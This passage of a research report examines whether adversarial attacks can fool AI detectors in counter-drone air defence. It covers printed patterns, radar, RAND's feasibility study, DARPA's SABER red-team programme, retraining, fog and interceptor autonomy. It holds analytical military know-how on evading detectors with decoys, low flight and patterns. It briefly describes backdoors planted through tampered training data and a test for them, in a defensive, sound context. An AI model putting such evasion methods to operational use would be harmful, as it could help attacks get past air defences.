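None of these experiments put a printed pattern on an attack drone or altered a drone's radar echo, so any conclusion about how well such an attack would work against a counter-drone system is an inference. The strength of that inference depends on the sensor.

#### The pixel limit

A camera pixel records the average of whatever it covers. If a drone three metres across spans ten pixels, each pixel covers a square 30 centimetres wide. If the drone were painted with one-centimetre black and white squares, each pixel would cover 900 of them and record plain grey. The attacker could still control the average shade of each patch of the drone, but ordinary paint does that too.

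The attacker's advantage over random noise also shrinks when there are fewer pixels to alter. In the simple classifier example, it was a factor of √10,000, or 100. For a drone that fills a ten-by-ten-pixel square, it is √100, or 10, and for a pattern covering only a quarter of that square, it is 5. These factors come from a toy model, so they illustrate the direction of the effect but not its size in a real network.

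The experiments used much larger targets. At the resolution Shrestha and colleagues give as typical, a decal two metres wide spans about 36 pixels. Attacks on thermal cameras also use large targets. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) reviews studies that fooled thermal detectors of people and vehicles, and argues that existing defences are weak partly because they neglect how thermal images differ from ordinary ones. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), an attack on thermal detectors of people, used only people more than 120 pixels tall, because smaller targets made training and testing unstable. Its pattern was a quarter as wide as the person was tall, with a minimum width of 30 pixels. On a drone ten pixels tall, a pattern of the same proportion would be two or three pixels wide.

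A printed pattern is therefore unlikely to help an attack drone avoid detection at long range, where many drones appear as small as those in CST Anti-UAV. This does little to help the defender, though, because detectors already miss most drones of that size without a pattern.

The limit weakens as an interceptor closes in. If each pixel of its camera covers one metre at one kilometre, a three-metre drone spans ten pixels at 300 metres and 30 pixels at 100 metres. An interceptor that gains 20 metres a second on the drone would spend its last 15 seconds inside 300 metres and its last five inside 100. A pattern could in principle matter in those seconds, but it would have to work quickly, from a changing angle, and on a tracker that may have been following the drone for some time.

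#### Vehicles from above and drones from below

The three printed-pattern studies hid vehicles from a camera above them, whereas a ground-based air defence camera sees an attack drone from the front or below. A car presents a broad, flat roof to a camera overhead, often at a steady angle, but the ground camera's view of a drone changes as the drone passes. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the attack's success rate fell from 29 per cent when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead to zero when it was more than 60 degrees away. A pattern on a drone would probably also lose effect as the drone turned, but the simulation covered only vehicles and one network.

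A car detector can rely on roads and parking spaces as cues, which an attacker can disrupt by laying strips on the ground. An attacker cannot place anything in the sky around a drone, so the only way to change the background is to fly the drone in front of buildings or trees, where detectors already do worse.

#### Radar

A printed pattern affects radar only if its materials change the echo. To mislead a micro-Doppler classifier physically, an attacker would have to change how the drone's moving parts move or reflect radio waves, and the drone needs those parts to fly. The experiment on human movements shows that small changes to the processed recording can defeat a network, but not that any physical object could produce those changes. Dong and colleagues still list resistance to deceptive signals as an open problem for drone detection.

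The time-shift result probably carries over more directly. A radar may begin recording when a drone emerges from behind a hill and lose it a second later. If a drone classifier has the same weakness as these two networks, its accuracy could then fall by about ten points, even if the attacker knows nothing about the software. Engineers can measure this drop by testing the classifier on the same recordings with different start times.

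## Whether laboratory attacks matter in war

An attacker has reason to use a laboratory method only if it works at battlefield distances and does better than cheaper alternatives. RAND, an American research organisation, has made the fullest case that such methods usually do neither. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American military systems than academic research implies. Most of their evidence holds up, but it is harder to judge how far their conclusion applies to air defence, because they studied hiding objects from surveillance aircraft.

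### RAND's case

The team imagined an American force using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to find one valuable enemy asset. Trained software examines each feed because people can look at only a small part of it. Another program combines the results, and people check the findings. The team assumed that the enemy would have to alter physical things, such as paint, reflective surfaces or its own transmissions. An intruder who could alter data inside American networks could do worse damage by other means.

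#### What the attacker needs to know

The first experiment was digital and measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. The team trained a deliberately simple network on a standard research collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. The network labelled 73 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. The team then altered the images, assuming a different level of attacker knowledge each time.

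| What the attacker knows | Correct labels after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's internal numbers | 8% |
| The training images and the network's design | 10% |
| The training images only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so even the least informed attacker made the network almost useless. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a good substitute network was easy to build because the photographs in the collection resemble one another closely. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor raised the target network's accuracy under attack only from 18 to 20 per cent, but a real opponent might also have to guess the defender's camera, viewing angle and landscape. The attacker in this experiment could also change every pixel, which nobody can do to a real scene by painting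 one object in it.

#### The flight tests

To test whether the attacks worked outside a computer, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property with desert, dense foliage and a few buildings while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 120 metres. They put printed patterns on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. They used three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead pictures, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detectors.

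In digital tests, the patterns cut detection to nearly zero on all three detectors. In the real footage, they still confused the detectors at about 30 metres, and two marked the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly, and the effect disappeared.

The flight tests also have weaknesses. They used a single vehicle, a Jeep, and none of the detectors had a category for Jeeps. One detector often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a pattern, and two had no desert scenes in their training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of height with example frames but do not report a failure rate for each height.

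Later work supports the general finding but not the exact limit. Shrestha and colleagues' simulated attacks also weakened with height, but Woo and Lee's roof pattern still had some effect at about 60 metres. The limit depends on the camera, the detector and the size of the pattern.

Surveillance aircraft fly much higher than the drone did. With the same camera, a one-metre pattern that works from 30 metres would have to be about 250 metres wide to work from 7,600 metres, the altitude in RAND's comparison. Military cameras have longer lenses, so the team estimates a smaller pattern, though still at least the size of a football field. A pattern that large is feasible only for a target that seldom moves.

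#### Cheaper ways to hide

The team also compared adversarial attacks with simpler ways of fooling software. Speaker-recognition software identified the right person in Mandarin recordings 82 per cent of the time. A published adversarial method, which adds static too faint to notice, reduced this to 70 per cent. Plain white noise reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the sampling rate (the number of sound measurements per second) reduced it to 32 per cent.

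The comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial method's inventors designed it to fool speech-transcription software. It succeeded every time on that task, when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and no radio link was involved. The experiment is good evidence that crude methods can defeat trained software, but weaker evidence that they work better than sophisticated ones.

In the radar experiment, the team simulated reflectors on vehicles in radar images. The detector's score fell from 57 to 32 per cent, then returned to 56 after the team retrained it on images with reflectors. The reflectors would also draw attention because they appear as bright spots that older software can find. An enemy with the right transmitter could instead insert false objects into the radar image, which would fool people as well as software. That enemy would gain nothing by using a signal that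 fools only a neural network.

Likewise, if an attack drone can fly below the radar horizon, its makers do not need to study the classifier that would have labelled its echo.

#### Several sensors at once

Zhang and colleagues regard sensor fusion as a further safeguard, because a printed pattern that fools a camera does not affect a radar or a radio receiver. But they describe a case in which several sensors failed together without any attacker. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and by their account two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among the sensors would have been wrong.

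A fault in the tracking made this worse. The software changed its label for the woman at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and American accident investigators reported that this version would have avoided the collision. A counter-drone system with the same fault would lose a good track whenever its classifier relabelled the drone, which would probably happen often when the drone flew through clutter.

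#### Support since 2022

Other specialists share some of RAND's doubts. A National Academies committee found in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the U.S. Air Force, that existing research concentrates on attacks that need free access to the model. The committee judged these unlikely to be practical against systems with ordinary computer security. The slides for Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a talk on a security analysis method, quote a 2025 complaint that attack researchers tend to maximise efficiency without thinking enough about real-world effects. RAND's team had also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the published results were hand-picked.

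The strongest later evidence against RAND's position is an attack by Gazit and colleagues on drone detectors that pick up radio signals. The attack usually worked over the air. RAND's objection about scale does not apply to it, because a radio signal does not have to be large enough for a camera to resolve. However, Gazit and colleagues tested the attack only inside an office, so the experiment does not show that it would work across a battlefield.

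### Where air defence differs from surveillance

A surveillance force may have days to find its target, while a gun crew or interceptor has minutes or seconds. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a pattern that defeats the detector in 99 per cent of frames would still leave one correct detection every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which they thought was enough for good software to track a vehicle accurately. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second covers about 165 metres between detections. An interceptor 300 metres behind it and gaining 20 metres a second would get four or five detections before reaching it.

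That estimate assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated, as the team note, but such errors tend to cluster. In 100 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, a 1 per cent success rate means the detector succeeds in 30 frames. If those frames all fell within the same second, the system would have no detections for the other 99 seconds.

The scale objection holds for most of an attack drone's flight and weakens only in the last few hundred metres of an interceptor's approach.

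#### What human review can catch

In RAND's scenario, people check what the software has found. This protects against false positives, but a hidden object produces no detection to check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that defenders are at a disadvantage in noticing false negatives, and recommend that staff watch the software for patterns of failure. During a raid, a crew may not notice such a pattern until drones have got through.

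The human check may also shrink. In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Under current practice, as the doctrine describes it, a person initiates the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Systems that initiate actions are therefore only a possibility, but they would leave fewer people in a position to correct the software.

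#### Decoys and low flight

Zhang and colleagues left decoys to future work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. But they noted that a flood of false positives could occupy the people who check detections until the defenders had to ignore the software. Leaving out decoys is a large omission for air defence, since Russia and Ukraine have both launched them in great numbers.

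They expected defenders to adapt, because engineers can retrain the software on each decoy it mistakes for a weapon. Retraining can't work when decoys and weapons differ only in what is inside, and crews with cheap interceptors may have reason to fire at suspected decoys anyway.

Low flight helps the attacker in a similar way. Lenhard and colleagues' detector did far worse in urban scenes than against the sky, even though nobody was trying to fool it. An attacker who flies among buildings can exploit that weakness without knowing anything about the model, and can discover the tactic by noticing which drones reach their targets.

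Flying low also weakens the argument from sensor fusion, because it makes detection harder for both camera and radar, while a printed pattern affects only the camera. Suppose, for illustration, that the two sensors' errors are unrelated, and that against open sky the camera misses a drone 20 per cent of the time and the radar 10 per cent. Both then miss it 2 per cent of the time. Near rooftops, the camera might miss it 70 per cent of the time and the radar, because of clutter, 50 per cent, so both would miss it 35 per cent of the time.

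Decoys and low flight also defeat human operators and radars that run on fixed rules, so their success in Ukraine doesn't prove a flaw specific to trained models. The RAND study argues that adversarial methods are usually a poor way to evade trained perception, partly because ordinary concealment is often cheaper and works better. That doesn't show that trained perception is hard to evade, and attackers may still get past the software regularly.

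### DARPA's plan to find out

RAND treated the practical obstacles as a reason to think the risk from adversarial attacks low, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, considers it largely unknown because researchers have mostly run the attacks in simulations or carefully controlled surroundings. According to *SABER*, DARPA's web page for a programme to test military AI, such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings".

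The SABER programme aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy and attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective contractors in the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that no such team existed for AI in battlefield use. The Pentagon also lacked suitable tools, a testing ground and rules for certifying a red team.

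Bastian thinks earlier research focused too narrowly on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the links that carry data between them. SABER's red team may therefore combine physical objects, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the AI fails as a result. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said the effect of such combinations was the main thing researchers had not fully explored.

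#### The exercises

The plan covers 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking an autonomous ground vehicle on rough terrain, then nine months attacking a small autonomous drone. The last two months are for writing up. In the first exercise, the defenders try to raise the vehicle's average speed and the red team tries to reduce it. In the second, the measure is how often the drone completes a reconnaissance or strike mission.

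DARPA scores the red team on the damage it does and on what the attack costs in time and money:

score = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both adjusted to a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. For the drone exercise, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the red team's measure. Putting that rate directly into the formula would lower the score as the attacks improved, so DARPA presumably means the success rate under attack.

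Suppose performance has a weight of one half, and time and cost one quarter each. A sophisticated attack halves the vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, but it is slow and expensive to prepare, so T and C are both 0.8 and it scores about 1.5. A crude attack cuts the speed by only 30 per cent, so P is 0.7, but T and C are both 0.2, and it scores about 2.2. The formula thus allows for RAND's point that a cheap method can be the better choice even when it does less damage.

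The design could also test RAND's other arguments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive several levels of access to the system it attacks, from full knowledge to almost none, and will have to consider effects on more than one sensor. DARPA will also vary how easily the defenders can notice the attacks.

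Neither exercise involves an air-defence system. The drone is the closer match because its camera moves freely through the air like an interceptor's. DARPA told applicants to assume the systems operate independently, so the exercises will probably show little about saturation or about software that tracks many drones at once.

#### Results so far

DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. The latest public step is a $3.9 million contract with the defence company BAE Systems, which Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The official notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), dates the award to 1 February. If the 24 months began then, the ground-vehicle exercise would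 have started around June 2026 and the drone exercise would start around March 2027.

The public may learn little even after that. SABER is a secret programme, and its contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. A lack of published successes will therefore be poor evidence that the attacks failed.

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

American policy already requires some testing against a simulated enemy. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, makes the Pentagon's director of operational testing responsible for judging whether weapons have met rigorous standards "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". The National Academies committee quoted this passage from the January 2023 version. The passage covers only weapons under that director's oversight, and it does not specify whether the simulated enemy may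 learn from one trial to the next.

A single test can miss a weakness that an attacker would find over repeated raids. Suppose an attacker tries a new variation in every raid, and each has a 10 per cent chance of evading the defence reliably. A test with one variation would miss the problem nine times out of ten. The attacker would have a 65 per cent chance of finding a variation that works within ten raids, and an 88 per cent chance within 20. A realistic test would let the red team observe the results, change its method and try again.

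In DARPA's SABER programme, a red team attacks each system at the end of months one, three, six and nine of the exercise, and DARPA wants its score on the last attempt to be 40 per cent higher than on the first. The programme does not pay for improvements to the defenders' systems, though the red team will share what it learns with the defenders. SABER will therefore test how quickly an attacker improves more than how an attacker and a defender respond to each other.

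#### What the National Academies recommended

The committee thought that benchmark collections are inadequate for simulating attacks in real operations. It also found that defences designed against known attacks don't work against new ones, and that making a model more resistant often lowers its normal performance. It advised the Air Force to fund research into this trade-off, using both known and novel attacks, so that fielded systems keep working under attack. It wanted researchers to explore options such as having a person step in.

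The committee considered attacks that need free access to the model impractical, but it did not dismiss the danger. An attack developed on a similar model can also work on the target, and an enemy can use camouflage, concealment and deception, which require no access. The committee proposed two kinds of red-team exercise. In the first, which is closer to what attack drones do today, the enemy relies on physical tricks and never breaks into American computers. In the second, the enemy tries to break in first and then attacks the AI.

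Even a thorough test would miss some attacks. In a backdoor attack, an enemy tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual marking. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so they cannot be sure that a model has no backdoor. The National Academies committee suggested that they plant a backdoor of their own and check whether a separate monitoring program notices when the model starts to fail.

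#### Policy in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered national-security agencies to adopt AI faster. The order also calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and requires the Pentagon to issue a policy update (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). These aims are too general for a testing officer to use in deciding how many attempts to allow a red team or how much to tell it about the model.

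People also disagree about which weapons such rules cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them. The definition could matter for an interceptor that a pilot launches and guides most of the way but that steers itself for the last few seconds, when a manoeuvre or a cluttered background is most likely to make its tracker fail.

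The Pentagon's counter-drone task force adopted common testing standards for counter-drone equipment earlier in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DroneSec Lands DOW JIATF-401 UxS Threat Intel Contract*. Common standards let buyers compare products under equal conditions. But if every product faces the same drones on the same flight paths, manufacturers can tune their software to the test, and a pass is weak evidence that a product will work against an attacker who changes routes after each raid. Testers could keep a fixed course for comparison and add a second stage in which a red team chooses the routes, decoys and timing.

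## How defenders adapt, and what it costs them

When a test or a raid exposes a weakness in a trained detector, the natural remedy is to collect recordings of the new threat and train the detector on them. The computing is fairly cheap, but the bigger problem may be that the detector stops finding drones it used to find.

### Retraining on new threats

If engineers retrain a network only on examples of small, distant drones, it can lose its ability to find large, close ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The loss doesn't show up in the training scores because training corrects and scores the network only on the examples engineers supply.

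In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, an October 2026 study, researchers in Amsterdam trained one thermal detector on three datasets in sequence and, after each stage, tested it again on footage from the first. Most drones in the first dataset cover between 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. The second, Anti-UAV410, has a wider mix of sizes. In the third, CST Anti-UAV, 88 per cent of the drones cover less than 16 by 16 pixels, and none are large.

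At the second stage, the researchers used knowledge distillation, keeping a frozen copy of the old network and penalising the new one when its outputs differed from the copy's. At the third stage they retrained twice, first without protection and then with 300 images from the first dataset mixed in, 75 from each of four size groups. The table gives average precision.

| Detector | First dataset, all drones | First dataset, large drones | Dataset just learned |
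|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 0.673 | 0.461 | 0.673 |
| After stage 2, with distillation | 0.640 | 0.494 | 0.428 |
| After stage 3, no protection | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.083 |
| After stage 3, with 300 typical old images | 0.362 | 0.079 | 0.064 |
| After stage 3, with 300 random old images | 0.451 | 0.129 | 0.064 |

Unprotected retraining cut the detector's original score by 90 per cent and brought very little improvement on the new footage. By the second pass through the new data, the detector had stopped finding large drones.

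The network's weights changed less in the third stage of training than in the second, which suggests that the new training did not simply overwrite its ability to detect large drones. The researchers tentatively suggest that nothing in the new footage reinforced that ability, while strong corrections for tiny drones dominated the parts of the network that all sizes share. Adding a few old images supplies the missing examples of large drones. Picking the most typical images worked no better than picking at random within each size group, so the balance of sizes probably matters most. But the researchers ran each version of the third stage only once, and the change in training settings from the second stage may account for some of the loss.

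With distillation, the network kept 95 per cent of its original score. The researchers did not run the second stage without distillation, and the network might have kept much of that score anyway because the second dataset resembles the first.

A target appears larger in an interceptor drone's camera as the interceptor approaches. A drone that spans ten pixels at 300 metres would span 64 at about 50 metres. A detector retrained only on distant drones might therefore find the target but lose it just before impact. This is an inference, because the three datasets mostly show small quadcopters. An attacker could also bring back an older type of drone, as Russia did with the Parodiya after a break of several months.

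Engineers can guard against this by storing old footage and retesting every update on it. This needs almost no storage, since 300 images were only 0.2 per cent of the first training set, but the protection lowered the score on the new footage by nearly a quarter. The whole experiment, including repeats, took about 100 hours on a supercomputer, so retraining at that scale is feasible overnight or over a few days. The researchers did not try it on the smaller computers that a field unit would have.

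### Training for fog

Engineers can also train a detector for bad conditions in advance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing so. The researchers added artificial fog of ten thicknesses to ordinary colour video of drones. They trained one detector on clear video only and another on an equal mixture of clear and foggy video. They trained each version three times, averaged the results, and scored them using a stricter form of average precision that also rewards accurate bounding boxes.

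| Fog | Trained on clear video | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Level 1, the thinnest | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Level 3 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| Level 5 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Level 7 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| Level 10, the thickest | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The detector trained on clear video lost a third of its score in the thinnest fog. It found 92 per cent of the drones in clear air, but only 38 per cent by the third fog level. The boxes it drew were about as accurate as before, so fog mostly made it miss drones. A test with one clear set and one very foggy set would not have shown how sharply performance drops even in thin fog.

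Levy Birkental and colleagues found that training on the mixture lowered the clear-weather score by 9 per cent. The share of detections that were false rose from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent, and the share of drones missed rose from 8.1 to 10.4 per cent, although the researchers describe the drop as extra false alarms rather than missed drones.

Whether fog training is worthwhile depends on how often fog occurs. The training gains 0.320 in level 5 fog and loses 0.052 in clear air. If every frame counts equally, it is worthwhile once about 14 per cent of frames have fog of that thickness. In the thinnest fog the gain is smaller, and the break-even share is about 30 per cent. The share that matters is that of attack drones arriving in fog, which may be higher than the share of foggy nights, since Ukrainian crews believe that Russia times launches for bad weather. A defender who can measure visibility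 could also keep both versions and switch between them.

The artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where the camera operator usually kept the drone. Real fog thickens with distance. When the team spread the fog evenly, the detector trained on clear video did better, scoring 0.114 at the thickest level, but its score still fell most steeply in thin fog. The team tested only one detector and no thermal cameras.

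### Networks of sensors

Training cannot make a camera see through fog, so defenders add sensors that fail in other conditions. RAND also recommended this safeguard against printed patterns. Ukraine has done this on a national scale. According to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, Ukraine's first difficulty with Gerans was tracking them, because they flew below the radar horizon of most defence sites, so more of them could reach a target than the local crews could handle. The first Patriot system that Ukraine lost faced 75 Gerans in succession. The defenders shot down 73, but the attack damaged the Patriot.

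Ukraine responded with dense networks of cheap microphones, mobile spotting teams and a shared digital map. Microphones near a drone's path can detect it when a distant radar cannot, so the network partly substitutes for raised antennas. RUSI's account is good evidence that this solved much of the tracking problem for low, slow drones, but weaker evidence of how many still get through, since drones that no sensor reports are hard to count.

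Jet-powered drones make microphones less useful. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so the noise of a propeller drone two kilometres away takes six seconds to arrive, and the drone has moved 300 metres by then. A jet drone flying at 450 kilometres an hour, six kilometres up, would move more than two kilometres before its sound reached the ground. Software can correct for the delay using the drone's course and speed, but estimating those requires several microphones or another sensor.

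Trials of combined sensors are usually run at short range. *TRIDENT* (Alla, Yahia and Loscri, 2025) combined a microphone, a camera and a radio receiver, and trained networks to detect drones from quarter-second slices of data. Each detection took six milliseconds. The combination was right 96.9 per cent of the time on real recordings, but only 83.3 per cent after the team added interference to all three inputs. At four judgements a second, the system with the interference would make about 40 errors a minute, so it would need a tracker to smooth them out.

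Alla and colleagues flew two models of small consumer drone, at most 50 metres away horizontally. An attack drone crosses that distance in a second. If it follows a stored route, the radio receiver has nothing to detect, which leaves two of the three sensors. The team tested its own design but published the recordings and code, so other teams can check the result.

### Weapons against jet-powered drones

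Better detection helps only if a weapon can reach the drone in time. Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones brought down a large share of the propeller-driven Shaheds, but they are too slow for jet-powered drones, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* (2026). Borys Dolyna, who commands an interceptor company, said in that report that crews could sometimes hit certain jets when they slowed down to manoeuvre. But he warned that Russia was fitting drones with systems that detect an approaching object and automatically speed the drone up.

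#### Fighters and guns

Fighters have shot down many of the jet drones. The aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap put their share at about 80 per cent, in 24 Kanal's *F-16 і МіГ-29 збивають 80% реактивних "Шахедів"* ("F-16s and MiG-29s shoot down 80% of jet 'Shaheds'"). The monthly totals make this look high. Ukraine stopped roughly 2,700 jet drones in October 2026, so fighters would have shot down some 70 a day. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in August that Western-built fighters had destroyed "well-over" 2,500 Gerans and Gerberas since Ukraine began using the fighters against drones. That count leaves out Ukraine's Soviet-built fighters, and Kryvolap may have meant large raids only. The General Staff says only that fighters play a significant role, according to the Kyiv Independent.

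Missiles are scarce, so pilots save them by using cannon and cheap rockets. In 24 Kanal's *Пилоты сбивают до 10 реактивных "Шахедов" за раз* ("Pilots shoot down up to 10 jet 'Shaheds' at a time"), air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that an F-16 pilot could shoot down up to ten jet drones in one flight with the cannon. But the pilot has to fly close enough to risk hitting the debris.

Guns on the ground are much cheaper per shot. A Gepard, a tracked vehicle with two radar-guided guns, destroys a Shahed for about $300 to $1,000, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Quick Look at the Cheap Ways to Shoot Down Strike Drones*. Such guns are less useful against jets, according to the same article, and a country needs many of them because their range is short. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that mobile gun teams once made up to 80 per cent of successful Shahed interceptions, and put their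 efficiency at 20 to 40 per cent after the drones began to fly higher. The two figures measure different things, so the size of the drop is unclear. Ukraine has also turned to gun turrets that software aims, according to *Ukraine races to field faster interceptors as Russia hammers its energy grid* (Livingstone, 2026).

On 25 November a presidential adviser announced that a Ukrainian laser had brought down a jet drone for the first time. The laser reportedly has a power of four kilowatts and a range of up to one kilometre, and cloud and fog over Kyiv had kept it from working effectively until then, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian combat laser intercepts Russian jet-powered drone for first time*. A drone passing directly overhead at 450 kilometres an hour would stay in range for about 16 seconds, and the system would have to track it very precisely throughout. The laser and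 a ground robot were among six methods that Ukraine showed working against jets within 13 days, according to Katola (2026), *From laser to F-16 cannon*. One success with a method doesn't show how often it fails.

#### Faster interceptors

Most of the evidence that the new interceptor drones work comes from people who built or promoted them. Quantum WIY Industries, a Ukrainian-German company, announced that its SPYS interceptor had shot down a Geran-5 in combat tests, according to UA.NEWS's *The Ukrainian-German SPYS interceptor shot down a Russian Geran-5 jet*. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that an interceptor he had helped to develop shot down two Geran-5s in its first week (Kyiv Independent's *New interceptor drone destroys two Russian Geran-5 drones in first week*). Fedorov also posted video of the interceptions, which is stronger evidence than an announcement alone.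 Neither claim includes the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

Speed remains a problem even for these models. UA.NEWS gives the upgraded SPYS a top speed of 500 kilometres an hour and the Geran-5 a cruising speed of more than 450. An interceptor that is 50 kilometres an hour faster than its target needs 72 seconds to catch it from one kilometre behind, and the target flies nine kilometres in that time. Even a slower interceptor can meet the drone from the front, but at the speeds UA.NEWS gives, the two would approach each other at about 950 kilometres an hour, or 264 metres a second. If the interceptor's camera can make out the drone from 300 metres, it has just over one second to aim. In that time, a tracker that handles 45 frames a second would get about 50 frames, and one that handles eight would get nine.

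Attacking head-on therefore needs less engine power but much better perception. An industry source told Reuters (via The Straits Times) that head-on attacks would require AI-driven targeting that can calculate the drone's path precisely. Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of the air force, said that both automated and manually piloted interceptors had already made successful head-on attacks, but that the technique needed more work before wide use.

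### When software replaces the operator's eye

In June 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a system that automates 95 per cent of an interception, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* (2026) reports that the operator watches targets on a screen, chooses one and orders the strike. The system then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the Shahed and locks on. Fedorov said the system had passed combat testing in the Kharkiv region.

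The 95 per cent is the share of the work that the software does, not a success rate, and Fedorov did not explain how the makers calculated it. The announcement is good evidence that the system has worked at least once in combat, but little evidence of how it performs in cloud or against a drone that turns.

The operator approves a track before the software selects a target in the camera's picture. The target is usually the object the operator approved, but it may not be if the track is wrong by hundreds of metres or another aircraft is nearby. An interceptor pilot, by contrast, watches the picture until the end and can break off.

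The interceptor's camera software can then fail in two ways, which need different remedies. If it misses the drone, the interceptor flies around without a target. The crew lose an interceptor or some time, but they can usually tell that the attempt failed and may be able to send another. If the software locks on to the wrong object, the interceptor may hit a friendly drone or a building, and from the ground this can look like a success unless someone reviews the video. Having a person approve the track prevents some of these mistakes, for example by excluding a known friendly aircraft, but it cannot correct what the software does afterwards.

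Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, as fog training did in clear weather. A person watching a screen can dismiss a false detection, but an interceptor that acts on one may strike the wrong thing. Engineers can therefore reasonably require stronger evidence before letting it lock on, such as agreement over many frames, though a head-on approach leaves few frames to spare.

The sky is also getting more crowded with friendly aircraft, because fighters and interceptors hunt the same drones. About 100 Ukrainian companies have joined a programme that lets them form their own air-defence groups under the air force's operational control, and half have active units. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for a target can be expensive, as when Kuwait shot down three American fighters.

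#### What a final check would cost

Suppose a person takes three seconds to confirm the target on camera. If the interceptor is chasing the drone and closing at 50 kilometres an hour, it gets about 40 metres closer in that time, so the delay matters little. In a head-on approach, the gap shrinks by almost 800 metres. The camera could make out the drone only from 300 metres, so the interceptor would have passed it before the person answered.

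A check before launch also delays the interceptor. In three seconds, a propeller-driven drone covers about 150 metres and a jet 375. That delay is usually acceptable for one target, but in a raid it adds up if one person has to approve every launch. As drones get faster, the human decision moves back to before launch, when the person knows least about what the object is. One compromise is to use chases where the interceptor is fast enough, with a person watching, and to allow unsupervised head-on attacks only in areas closed to friendly aircraft. Defenders would then miss some interceptions and lose the use of some airspace for their own aircraft.

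Automated interceptors running the same software also tend to fail in the same way. Pilots have different habits, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, but an attacker who finds a background or a turn that defeats one automated interceptor can use it against all the others with that software until the next update. Software has an advantage when attacks go on day and night, because it doesn't tire, and Ukraine could use more interceptors than its thousand or so trained crews can fly by hand.

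### How fast each side adapts

Russia began protecting its reconnaissance drones against interceptors in 2024. Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones* (2026) describes receivers that detected an approaching interceptor's video signal and switched on a jammer. Programmed evasive manoeuvres also appeared at that time, and rear-facing cameras followed in 2025. On 1 September 2026, Beskrestnov reported that a drone had fired a net at its pursuer.

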